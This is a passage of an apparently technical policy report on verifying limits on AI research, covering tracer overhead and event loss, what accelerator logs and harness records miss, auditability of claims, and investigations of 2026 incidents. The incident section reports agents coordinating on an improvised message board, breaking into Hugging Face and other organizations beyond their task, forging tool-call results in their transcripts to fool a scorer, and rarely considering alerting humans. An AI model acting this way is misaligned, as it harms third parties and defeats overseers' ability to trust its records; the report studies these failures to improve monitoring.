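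AgentSight's low figure has held up in a later test, though neither measurement is precise. Zheng and colleagues ran each task only three times with tracing and three times without. Bao and colleagues repeated the comparison on three similar tasks with five runs each and found increases of 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7%, which again average 2.9%. Adding AgentLoupe's own labels brought the increase to between 4.5% and 8.0%. Agent-Warden added 0.2% to 3.5% in a test that repeatedly created processes and files. Bühler and colleagues compared ten monitored with ten unmonitored runs of each of twelve tasks and found no significant slowdown. The monitored runs had the faster median in eight of the twelve tasks, which must be chance. An agent's running time varies so much that their test could have detected only large effects.

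Low overhead is also less impressive if the tracer loses events. Houssel and colleagues tested for lost events using workloads with a known number of events, such as 50,000 program starts in a row. The four tools that assemble events into a graph of causes lost 90% to 100% of the events in most workloads. A fifth tool, eAudit, lost none and had some of the lowest overhead, but it produces only a raw stream of events that someone else has to assemble into a graph. These were stress tests, and most agent sessions would generate events much more slowly. But an agent that unpacks a large dataset or compiles a big program might come close to the tested rates for a few minutes.

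These losses affect how much a missing event can prove. Bühler and colleagues call their system-level evidence "complete" at the boundary with the operating system. For the study of the 88 successes, they used Linux's built-in audit facility, which is also used by SPADE, one of the tools that lost most of its events. AgentSpy may not have lost any events in its much lighter tests, but a verifier should ask for a count of dropped events before concluding from a trace that something did not happen.

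### Purpose, other machines and control of the tracer

Like power traces, machine events alone rarely show why an agent did something. The two people who judged Bühler and colleagues' reports had to check the harness record when the purpose of an action was unclear. In a separate security test, AgentSpy's rules detected 14 of 18 harmful actions with no false alarms. All four misses were the same change to a code repository's settings, which would be harmless in some tasks. Cui and colleagues say that Agent-Warden does not recover the intent behind a prompt. AgentSight and ExecWeave can supply a reason only because they also collect text from the model or the harness.

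A tracer also covers only the machine it runs on. Wong and Chen note that for a call to a remote service, a tracer can record the local connection but not the processes at the other end. Covering the twenty training runs of the learning-rate sweep would require tracers on the cluster's machines and a shared identifier, such as the job number, to link their traces to the agent's session. AgentLoupe and Agent-Warden keep their labels in the kernel of a single machine, so the job's processes on the cluster would not have them.

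These systems are better protected against an agent than against the people who run the machine. Zheng and colleagues call the points where they observe the agent "tamper-proof", and Houssel and colleagues confirm that by default only privileged users can load eBPF programs or kernel modules. This makes it harder for an agent with an ordinary account to interfere. But an administrator can stop the tracer, change its filter or edit the files it produces. Cui and colleagues assume that the kernel and the software that loads their tracer are trustworthy. ExecWeave saves a list of checksums for its files, but Wong and Chen say this does not protect against an adversary who can rewrite both.

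In a frontier developer's data center, the administrators work for the developer, so a trace has the same weakness as a ledger the developer keeps. The trace is an independent record only if someone else administers both the tracer and the machine it runs on.

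## Processor work and small jobs that accelerator logs do not show

A tracer has to run on the agent's own machine, and a developer may refuse to allow that. Monitoring only the accelerators would be less intrusive, but it would miss the work agents do on ordinary processors, which is much of what they do. It could also overlook many of their experiments, which are tiny compared with a frontier training run.

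### Steps that need no accelerator

In the learning-rate session, only the twenty training runs need a GPU. The agent can open the paper, edit `schedule.py`, run the unit test, write `sweep.yaml`, submit the jobs and compare the losses on a machine without an accelerator. Compiling code, searching a repository and most data cleaning don't need one either. The language model that chooses each step also runs on accelerators, but these may be in another company's data center.

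Some tools use a GPU only briefly. In *Agentic CPU-GPU Scheduling for Heterogeneous AI Workloads*, Lu and Reda (2026) timed 19 tools of the kind agents call, once on a GPU and once on a CPU.

| Tool | On the GPU | On the processor |
|---|---|---|
| Parse a server log | No GPU version | 638 ms |
| Extract the text of a PDF | No GPU version | 8 ms |
| Merge documents | 39 ms | 14 ms |
| Search a vector index | 18 ms | 43 ms |
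| Classify the sentiment of a text | 7 ms | 450 ms |
| Generate text with a model of one billion parameters | 447 ms | 8,482 ms |

Eleven of the 19 tools ran more than five times faster on the GPU, not counting loading time. The sentiment classifier takes about a second to load onto the GPU, so the processor finishes a single text sooner. Developers therefore have ordinary reasons to run small models on processors, and accelerator logs don't record that work.

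Some facilities that serve agents consist mostly of processors. *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (Adiletta, Ji and colleagues, 2026) mentions a scheduling system called SwarmX, which its developers evaluated on infrastructure with nearly one million processor cores and 1,000 GPUs, or about a thousand cores per GPU.

### How much time agents spend in tools

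*Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much time five agent programs spent in the model and in their tools. Each program ran five times on two systems, one with a 64-core Intel processor and an Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 GPU, and the other with a 72-core Nvidia processor and a faster H200 GPU. The models had at most 32 billion parameters and ran on these GPUs, not at a remote provider.

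| Task | Time in tools, slower GPU | Time in tools, faster GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions from a 115 GB text collection | 81–83% | Up to 89% |
| Calculate the shapes of large molecules | 85% | 88% |
| Summarize web pages (without fetching them) | 48–55% | 40–45% |
| Write and run code | 25–38% | Up to 65% |
| Solve math problems with an online calculator | About 12% | About 23% |

So in the heaviest cases, the model accounts for little more than a tenth of the running time. Two of the five researchers work at Intel, which sells processors, but one of them also coauthored a study with nearly the opposite result. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) found that model inference took 71% to 98% of the time and tools took 2% to 29%. They ran Claude Code with two open models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-31B, on a server with two H100 GPUs. The tasks came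 from five benchmarks covering data analysis, general assistance, software engineering and command-line work.

### Why the measurements differ

Much of the difference comes from the tasks. In the retrieval workload of Raj and colleagues, a fixed program searches the whole text collection and then queries the model once. Claude Code went back to the model after every round of tool calls, on average 12 to 62 times per task in most configurations. The result also depends on the input within chemistry, where the model took more than half of the time for medium-sized molecules.

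The results for coding are closer together. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that commands took 39% of the time across three coding benchmarks with Gemini 3 Flash, which ran on Google's remote service. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied 144 runs of Claude Code on software-repair tasks. Tools took an average of 19.8% of the active time with Claude Haiku 4.5, which ran remotely, and 34.9% with GLM-4.7-Flash, which ran on a local GPU. The share for single tasks ranged from 0% to 86%. On the software-engineering benchmark that Yuan and colleagues used, tools took at most 17.7%.

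The speed of the GPU matters too. If an agent spends time $T$ in tools and $M$ in the model, a GPU that runs the model $k$ times faster changes the share of tool time to

$$s = \frac{T}{T + M/k}.$$

With $T = 38$, $M = 62$ and $k = 3$, the share rises from 38% to 65%, although the agent does the same work. Raj and colleagues saw a rise close to this when they moved the coding agent to the faster system. When they ran 128 coding tasks at once, the H200 outperformed the other GPU by a factor of 2.8. The two systems also have different processors, so the GPU may not explain the whole change.

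Running more agents at once can shift the share in either direction. When Yuan and colleagues raised the number of simultaneous agents from 15 to 25, the model wrote a third as fast for each agent, because the GPUs ran out of memory for the agents' conversations. In the coding tests of Raj and colleagues, going from 64 to 128 simultaneous tasks mainly slowed the commands, which took 1.5 to 1.9 times as long.

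The studies define tool time differently. Yuan and colleagues count a subagent's whole run as a tool call, even though the subagent spends much of that time querying the model, so some of their tool time is accelerator work. They also count waiting for a web page as tool time, while Choi and colleagues list it separately. In the web-search tasks of Choi and colleagues, 49% of the time went to waiting for web services and 10.5% to tools on the local machine. Zheng and colleagues report that the operating system accounts for 55% to 60% of task time, far above their figures for tools, because the operating-system figure includes starting the container and the agent.

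These percentages don't measure how hard the processor worked. Zheng and colleagues found that their agents used on average about a tenth of one core on a 24-core machine. Adiletta and colleagues found that raising the processor's clock speed by 120% sped up the median command-line task by a factor of only 1.15, which suggests that most of the time outside the model went to something other than calculation. On the faster system tested by Raj and colleagues, commands took up to 65% of the coding agent's time, but they attribute only 10% to 16% of the energy used above idle to the processor when up to eight tasks ran at once.

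### Research agents and their experiments

The tasks in these studies are short. Even the slower of the two models in *AgentCgroup* needed only about eleven minutes per task on average. In AI research, one command can start hours of training. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports that Claude Code took 13.0 hours on average to produce a research paper, Codex 6.8 and Kimi Code 4.1. Experiments took up 67% to 83% of that time.

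In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), which doesn't train a model, an agent tries to improve programs that use a language model to write strategies for games about cooperation. One trial of a program takes two or three requests to a model, followed by 15 to 30 seconds of simulation. Twelve runs took 62.2 hours in total, and the research agent spent 41% of that time reading results, planning changes and editing code. It also processed about ten times as many tokens per round as one trial did, so most of the project's accelerator work was probably the agent's own inference.

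Neither running time nor GPU-hours measures the value of the research. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes one agent that tested about a hundred changes to an image-recognition model over ten weeks. A single early change produced roughly 80% of the total improvement on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Ranking the experiments by GPU time would instead put the final training runs first, because each took days on a much larger image collection.

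*ComputeWise* (2026) tests research agents on a simulated GPU that replays recorded training runs with their original timing. The agents used 22% of their GPU time for work that the answer did not need and left another 26% idle, so only about half contributed to the answer. More computing power does not necessarily help. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* reports that Codex's papers scored slightly lower when it was moved from older GPUs to eight H100s.

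An agent can also keep a GPU busy without making progress. One configuration in the study by Yuan and colleagues made 2,757 attempts to edit files on a data-analysis benchmark, and 95.4% failed. An accelerator log would show only a model generating text, as it would for an agent doing good work.

### Small jobs on large clusters

On shared clusters, most jobs are small, but the few large ones use much of the computing time. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) covers Perlmutter, a supercomputer that serves many sciences. There, 85% of GPU jobs used a single machine with four GPUs, for about 55 minutes on average. *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes a cluster that one organization used to develop language models, which is closer to a frontier developer's situation. Jobs on 17 or more machines made up only 3.3% of jobs there but took 73.3% of the GPU time.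 The paper cites Jeon and colleagues (2019) and Kokolis and colleagues (2025) for the same pattern elsewhere, so the pattern predates research agents.

A rule that selects jobs for inspection by size can miss most of them. If a verifier on the SAKURAONE cluster had inspected only jobs that used at least 17 machines, it would have covered almost three-quarters of the GPU time but missed 96.7% of the jobs.

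It would have missed many experiments by research agents, including Karpathy's five-minute runs and the rounds of Amazon's cheaper system. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent submitted about 150 jobs, and those that ran for at least five minutes had a median run time of roughly two and a half hours.

*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a larger project from ByteDance and three American universities, gave each of four Claude Opus 5.5 agents a machine with eight GPUs and asked them to train a small base model into a general assistant. After 104 hours and 500 jobs, the agents' model slightly outscored the version that the base model's developer had released.

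For comparison, suppose a developer trains a frontier model on 10,000 GPUs for 30 days. This takes

$$10{,}000 \times 30 \times 24 = 7{,}200{,}000 \text{ GPU-hours}.$$

If each of the twenty learning-rate runs took two hours on one GPU, the sweep would use 40 GPU-hours, or about 0.0006% of that.

| Project | GPU-hours | Share of the large run | Time in which the large run uses as much |
|---|---|---|---|
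| Twenty two-hour runs on one GPU | 40 | 0.0006% | 14 seconds |
| Karpathy's design, nonstop for 30 days on one GPU | 720 | 0.01% | 4 minutes |
| Safdar and Saadeldin's ten weeks | About 2,400 | 0.03% | 14 minutes |
| *Athanor*, with all GPUs in constant use | 3,328 | 0.05% | 20 minutes |

GPU-hours are a rough unit because the projects used chips of different speeds. But even if the comparison were off by a factor of ten, none of these projects would reach 1% of the large run's GPU-hours. In 30 days, Karpathy's design could complete up to 8,640 experiments, and *Athanor* matched the work of a professional team on a small model. Any limit on GPU-hours high enough to allow frontier training would also allow a very large number of such projects.

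The number of jobs does not reliably identify an agent either. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) reports that 150 users of a university's GPU cluster submitted 7,399 jobs in ten days, or about five per user per day. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent submitted fewer, about two per day. The *Athanor* agents submitted about 29 each per day, which would be unusual on that cluster, but scripts can submit jobs much faster. According to the *IN2P3 Computing Center 2024 Workload Dataset* (2026), one user of a French computing center submitted 27.9% of its 44.7 million jobs in a year, or about one every two and a half seconds.

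### What is left in an accelerator log

Agent research can appear in accelerator logs unless it runs entirely on processors.

| Activity | Trace in an accelerator log | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, editing, compiling, most testing and analysis | None, apart from idle time on reserved GPUs | The activity itself |
| A tool that uses a GPU for milliseconds | Some memory use and a very short burst of activity | Often enough detail to notice it |
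| A small training run | Activity, memory use and power for the whole run | The purpose, and any link to an agent |
| The agent's own inference | Activity on the machines that run the model | The purpose, and which requests belong to which project |

Idle GPU time is weak evidence of processor work because it is common. *Extracting Practical, Actionable Energy Insights from Supercomputer Telemetry and Logs* (2025) reports that about 75% of jobs on the supercomputer Polaris used their GPUs for half of their running time or less, counting any computation as use. A job in which an agent reserved a GPU and then spent an hour editing code would look like many of these.

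How very short GPU work appears in the logs depends on how often the monitor reads the counters. Lu and Reda's sentiment classifier takes 7 milliseconds, or 0.7% of a second. A monitor that reads utilization once a second in whole percentages, as many tools do, would record it as 0% or 1%. The 316 megabytes the classifier occupies in GPU memory would be easier to notice, as long as it stayed loaded.

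A two-hour training run is far too long to miss in this way. Every counter would register it, and Rahman and Tajdari's method or a power probe might identify it as training. But the log would not show why the run took place, and a rule with a reporting threshold would probably exempt it. A verifier that asked about every small run on a cluster would also be asking about thousands of permitted ones.

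The user account helps little here. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* infers each job's field from the user's group, which is enough to show that chemists reserved 38.2% of the GPU time. In a company where everyone works on AI, the same method would at best identify the team.

Most agent work leaves its largest trace in the agent's inference, but that trace may be in someone else's log. Choi and colleagues left GPU use out of their study because it occurs at the model's provider and can't be observed from the site that runs the agent. A frontier developer runs its own models, so its accelerator logs would include all of its agents' inference. They would also include inference for customers, possibly on the same chips, since a serving system handles many requests together. Yuan and colleagues could separate the agents on their server only because they put a gateway in front of the model and gave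 each agent its own key.

### What harness records add

A harness record shows most of the processor work that an agent does through its tools, which accelerator logs miss. Zheng and colleagues logged the type and time of every tool call, so they could break down the time agents spent on shell commands. Tests took 73.3% of that time with Claude Haiku and 44.5% with GLM, and installing packages took about 10%. Accelerator logs for the same tasks would show the model's activity and the pauses between requests.

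Command names show only part of what an agent did. When Yuan and colleagues sorted shell commands by program, up to 65.5% of one configuration's commands on a benchmark fell under "other". A command that starts with `python3` may clean data, run a test or train a model, so a reader also needs the script to tell which.

For small training runs, the most useful information these records add is the reason for each run. Safdar and Saadeldin required their agent to write an entry before every submission, giving its motivation, the relevant literature, the exact change and the expected cost. The agent added the result afterwards. If a change didn't help, the agent removed it from the code but kept the entry, so a reader can find the agent's stated reason for every small job, including the unsuccessful ones.

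Records of elapsed time can have large gaps. *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) uses activity logs to sort research agents' time into categories such as data preparation, training and evaluation. On one benchmark, the logs left at most 0.6% of any run unexplained. On another, 36% of a run by GPT-6 Astra was unexplained, and the log of a third run by the same model had entries in order but only one timestamp, so the researchers could not calculate any times. Even in the more complete logs, training time is a lower bound, because the researchers counted any period that combined training with another activity as the other activity.

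Someone can also launch a job outside the harness. If the agent writes `sweep.sh` to start twenty runs and a researcher submits it by hand, the harness record contains the script but not the launch. The runs would still appear in the scheduler's log and the accelerator log, but neither log would record why they were run.

To find such launches, a verifier would have to compare the records job by job. The missing sweep would change the 10,000-GPU cluster's monthly total of GPU-hours by only about six parts in a million, far less than crashes and restarts normally waste. Even a job-by-job comparison could miss the sweep on a reserved machine, where many experiments can share one scheduler entry.

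*Athanor* avoids some of these problems by giving agents only one command for using the GPUs. An agent uses it to request training or evaluation, and a separate service runs the job and records the request and the result. Zhou and colleagues also require a record of every command issued by the system's operator, who may be a person or an agent. Safdar and Saadeldin instead relied on written instructions that forbade training outside the scheduler. *Athanor*'s restrictions apply to the agents, but its operator has much wider authority. If a developer ran the same system, the developer's staff could presumably still start a job on the machines directly.

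Processor work outside the harness is harder to detect because neither the harness record nor the accelerator log includes it. A scheduler's log can include it if someone submitted it as a job. At the French center, only 0.1% of jobs went to the part of the cluster with GPUs, and the scheduler's log covers the rest in the same way. If a researcher starts a script directly on a machine, only a tracer on that machine would record it.

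An agent doing research this way would still have to query a model, and a capable model needs accelerators. Even if a developer bypassed both the harness and the scheduler, the requests would reach the machines that serve the model, where a gateway could record their content. The exception is a model small enough to run on a processor. Lu and Reda's one-billion-parameter model could run on one at about a nineteenth of its GPU speed, but a model of that size is unlikely to direct frontier research.

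## What the incident investigations of 2026 could reconstruct

After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators had to work out from the records what more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents had done over about a week, and why. This kind of reconstruction can fail because nothing recorded an event, because nobody read the record, or because the investigators could not obtain it. All three problems arose in 2026, and they need different remedies.

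The agents were working on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which each agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of them on July 7 and meant each to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had turned an internal service for software packages into a message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them joined the attack. Two of the three investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

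### Warnings and logs that nobody followed up

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. But The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that when Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, it did not know who was responsible. The company could see what the attacker had done on Hugging Face's machines, but not the attacker's task or reasoning.

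OpenAI had that information in its transcripts but did not know it. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, a security tool flagged unusual account activity, which staff traced to ExploitGym. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials, and had found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. So the two companies made the connection by comparing their separate records.

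There had been earlier signs. Around May 26, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board. On June 27, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using one, but on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. After an outage in early July, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator access to the package service. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

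Someone read the record in June, but it did not reach anyone who both understood it and could stop the tests. OpenAI has since expanded its automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. It estimates that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after it knew what to look for.

OpenAI also went back through millions of past training and test runs. It traced the first message on an improvised board to May 12, when an agent in a training run asked for a missing file. It also found that agents probed their surroundings more often as one of the main attacking model's training runs progressed. The runs had left enough evidence to measure this trend, but OpenAI did so only after the attack.

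OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own logs. In 141,006 evaluation runs, Anthropic found three incidents, involving six runs, in which its models had broken into real organizations (quoted in Willison, 2026). The earliest was in April, and the models wrongly assumed they were still in a simulated environment, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. Two of the three organizations had not noticed, according to *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026).

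Anthropic began the review on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day. It had identified all three incidents by July 24 and notified the organizations on July 27. The transcript of the earliest breach, from April, had existed for at least twelve weeks when the review began, and Anthropic found it in about a day. If Anthropic had deleted these transcripts after 30 days, as Claude Code does by default with its local session files, the April transcript would have been gone by the end of May.

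Occasional spot checks would probably have missed the six runs. About one run in 23,500 was involved, so a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had a 4% chance of including any of them. To find events this rare, a developer has to search every transcript, or at least read the ones that show some sign of trouble, such as a connection to an outside address.

### What the outside investigators received

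Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They could not search the company's systems, so they depended on the records it gave them. OpenAI found the first transcripts by searching for signs of particular steps in the attack. For the last visit, it used a much simpler rule and selected the ExploitGym transcripts from July 7 to 13 that contained the location of the main message board.

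| Visit | Transcripts | Entries from the message board | Sampled messages traced to the action that wrote them |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, then 285 | About 150,000, then 1.2 million | Not yet tested |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | 1.2 million | 3 of 15 messages about the attack |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | 93 of 100 messages of all kinds |

(There are far more entries than messages because agents split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces.)

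The last column shows how the investigators tested whether they had enough transcripts. They drew 15 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. OpenAI later searched for the same messages more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test with roughly 300 messages about the attack and could trace only 25%. Wijk and colleagues had therefore spent two visits studying a collection that lacked most of the attack.

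In the final test, the investigators traced 93 of the 100 sampled messages to a specific action and six more to a likely author. Given the sample size, the true share traceable to a specific action could be anywhere from about 86% to 97%, which is still a large improvement. But the test only measures how well the transcripts cover the board. If an agent took part without ever using the board, the search would have missed its transcript and the sample could not have included its messages. The investigators did find some communication outside the board, which they believe was a small minority.

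The larger collection let the investigators correct mistakes as well as add detail. From the smaller one, they had concluded that "PHASEONE" was a phase of a project, when it was the name of an agent that coordinated hundreds of others. They also discovered during the third visit that some agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts. A selection that looks reasonable can therefore mislead outsiders even if nobody intends it to.

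The investigators got the fuller set of records because they kept asking and OpenAI eventually agreed. They proposed a broader collection on August 3, but OpenAI at first chose to continue with the existing one because assembling more would take a lot of time. OpenAI invited them back after they warned in their second draft that most of the attack might be missing.

The investigation also covered only seven questions agreed with OpenAI, which left out how the behavior arose in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of the company's response. The agreed period began on June 26, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before July 6 and relied on OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical was missing. OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from the report, although the investigators state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important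 to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation, including the causes in training, to take weeks or months.

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions, although ordinary Claude Code session files include a timestamp on every line. OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 tool calls but said it could not do so for the whole collection in the time available.

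The investigators reconstructed the rest from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, for example in a reply from a web server. If an agent saw the time $t_a$ at message $a$ and $t_b$ at message $b$, they estimated the time of a message $i$ in between as

$$t_i = t_a + \frac{i-a}{b-a}\,(t_b - t_a).$$

Suppose an agent saw 10:00 at message 40 and 10:30 at message 100. The formula puts message 60 at 10:10. But if the agent waited 25 minutes for a command right after message 50, message 60 came at about 10:27.

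In a test against about 139,000 known times, the estimated times had a median error of 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours. The test favored stretches where agents saw the clock often, so the typical error elsewhere is probably larger. It would be larger still for research agents, which may wait hours for a training run between two messages.

### What the records established

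Using the transcripts and the board together, the investigators could follow an idea from one agent to the next. They identified the agent that posted the first message on the main board late on July 8, the successor that received its notes the next morning, and the agent that found working Hugging Face credentials on July 10. They also found that nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received assignments that traced back to that successor. From a single transcript, they could have seen that an agent was following instructions from an unfamiliar name, but not that the same name was directing hundreds of others.

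The transcripts also included the models' unedited reasoning, which neither Hugging Face's logs nor a record of network traffic could have shown. Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In the whole collection, the investigators found only three to six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human, and none of an agent trying to do so.

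The impossible tasks help explain why agents looked for other routes. OpenAI compared the board with its test results and found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

The two reports describe the purpose of the attack differently. OpenAI says the agents were trying to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. The second explanation fits the agents' reasoning better, because many were already sure that their task had no legitimate solution. A log of the files they took from Hugging Face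 could not show which explanation is right, because it would fit both.

Some events remain unexplained. At about 01:30 on July 12, many of the agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators suspect that something outside the agents ended the runs, but they don't know what. A job scheduler's log might have shown the cause.

### Missing and false entries

More than half of the transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity. The agents' containers sometimes reset, which erased the latest part of the transcript and returned the agent to an earlier state. The investigators estimate that these resets removed 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board. One agent found messages in its own name that it had no record of writing. Other transcripts ended too early, and in one case a program an agent had left running posted a message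 three and a half hours after the last recorded action.

The investigators could find these gaps because the board was a separate record, which kept a message even when the transcript had lost the action that produced it. But nobody had designed the board to check the transcripts, and nobody had protected it. By the time OpenAI copied it on July 20, agents had administrator access to the system that stored it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the contents in any important way, but they cannot rule it out.

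False entries are more troubling than gaps. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, agents had falsified tool calls, so the transcript showed a command that had not run or a result the command had not produced. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to return "SPOOFTEST". The agents were developing these methods to deceive a scorer they imagined. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious trial, but the investigators acknowledge that they could have missed subtler ones.

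OpenAI states that none of the observed attempts to manipulate the record of tool calls affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts, which came from OpenAI and which Wijk and colleagues describe as the real record rather than the local copies that agents could edit. OpenAI may have meant a different set of runs or logs. It may also have meant that no agent changed an entry after the software saved it, and the investigators found no such case either.

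A hash chain would not have detected the false tool calls, just as it missed aider's false entries in the experiments by Dai and colleagues. But here the agents, rather than the harness, falsified the results, and a harness that accurately logged what it received would have recorded those false results. A developer's good faith is therefore not enough to make a transcript reliable if the agent can interfere with the software that runs its commands.

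The rest of the transcript revealed the agents' deception. It recorded the actions they had to take to set it up, as well as their reasoning, where they wrote about it openly. An investigator could not count on either kind of evidence with a model that had learned to keep its plans out of its reasoning.

### Reading with the help of a model that took part

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so people could read only a small part of them. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol search the whole collection twelve times, each time for a different behavior, and then checked selected passages themselves. They used about $400,000 worth of model access, or roughly $300 per transcript, and their AI agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

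The agents made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool calls, and the later search for tampering still missed several of them. An attacking agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the agent that summarized the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive.

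GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. They did find that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Using a second model from another developer to check the analysis, at least on a sample, would have been useful.

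### From security tests to AI research

The agents in these cases were mostly taking cybersecurity tests, not doing AI research. But as in a large automated research project, thousands ran in parallel, some for days, and they divided the work, shared files and built on each other's results. Agents in a research project would collaborate openly, through a forum and a code store like those in Anthropic's experiment with nine copies of Claude. An investigator would need the transcripts and the records of those shared services, with matching names and times in both.

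Discovering a forbidden training run inside a developer's own data center would be harder. Hugging Face, as the victim of an attack, kept its own logs and announced the breach, and the announcement set off the chain of events that led Anthropic to its three incidents. A forbidden training run harms nobody who would notice it at the time, so an outside party would have to look without knowing whether there was anything to find.

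The investigators also had the cooperation of the developer, OpenAI, which wanted to know what had happened, and they could find nearly all the relevant transcripts by searching for the name of the message board. Forbidden research might use the same tools, code and vocabulary as permitted research, so no single search term would separate the two.

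## What a verifier could conclude from these records

A verifier of a limit on AI research would mostly have to confirm that something did not happen, without a victim's complaint or a useful search term to start from. Zhao and colleagues work out when records can settle such a claim. They define a claim about an agent as auditable only if it comes with a policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the required records and who writes each one, and a rule for reaching a verdict, and if the verifier can obtain the records. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable, however good the logs are, because nobody has specified what would count as unsafe.

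The definition adapts a standard step in auditing. Before accepting a job, an auditor asks whether suitable criteria exist and whether the evidence will be available. The two sides should agree on the criteria and the evidence before anyone examines the records. Otherwise a developer could see what its agents had done and then choose a definition of "restricted" that excluded it.

### A claim about March

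Suppose a developer claims that no agent at its site ran experiments on a restricted topic in March, and that an agreement restricts research on new learning-rate schedules for language models. An auditable version of this invented claim might look like this:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | The agreement's list of restricted topics, version 3 |
| Actions and period | Every training or evaluation job on the site's machines that ran an agent's code or that an agent launched, 1–31 March |
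| Records and writers | Harness records (the developer); scheduler log (an outside operator) |
| Decision rule | One authentic restricted job contradicts the claim. Support requires evidence that the records include every job, and a finding that each job was permitted. |

The claim needs to cover more than jobs that an agent submitted. Otherwise, a researcher could submit the agent's `sweep.sh` by hand and the claim would still be true. The wording in the table still leaves out experiments on machines that the developer rents elsewhere, which would need a separate claim.

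Zhao and colleagues allow three verdicts. If the harness record contains an authentic account of the learning-rate session, including the launch of job 48213, the March claim is contradicted, no matter how many other records are missing. If the verifier has evidence that the records cover every job and finds that all of the jobs were permitted, the claim is supported. In every other case the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it.

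A gap in the records is therefore not a violation by itself. If a storage failure destroyed the scheduler's log for 12 March, the claim could not be supported, but the loss would not show that an agent broke the rule that day. An agreement could still penalize the gap. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, and that nuclear inspectors may presume the refusal hides something worse. A similar rule for lost logs would give developers a strong reason to preserve their records.

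### Why clean records from the developer are not enough

Suppose the developer hands over its harness records for March and they contain only permitted experiments. Zhao and colleagues use a simple model to prove that these records cannot support the claim. In this model, the audited party (the agents and the team that runs them) writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave out an action but never records one that it did not take. An independent writer is outside the audited party's control and accurately records whatever passes through it. A *world* is one possible history of the period, including the records. A decision rule is *sound* if it supports only true claims and contradicts only false ones.

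Let $R(w)$ be the records that the rule reads in world $w$. The central lemma concerns two worlds with

$$R(w_1)=R(w_2),$$

where the claim is true in $w_1$ and false in $w_2$. A sound rule must answer "undecidable" in both. The rule reads the same records in both worlds, so it has to give the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in $w_2$, and "contradicted" would be wrong in $w_1$.

For the March claim, suppose the agents ran 400 permitted experiments in world $w_1$. In world $w_2$, they ran the same 400 and also the learning-rate sweep, but the developer kept the sweep's session out of the record. A verifier who reads only the harness records sees the same 400 entries in both worlds.

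The corollary on coverage extends this to any set of records. If someone could always add a forbidden experiment without changing the independent records, no sound rule based on those records can support the claim. This is the case whenever the developer writes all the records, because none of them are independent.

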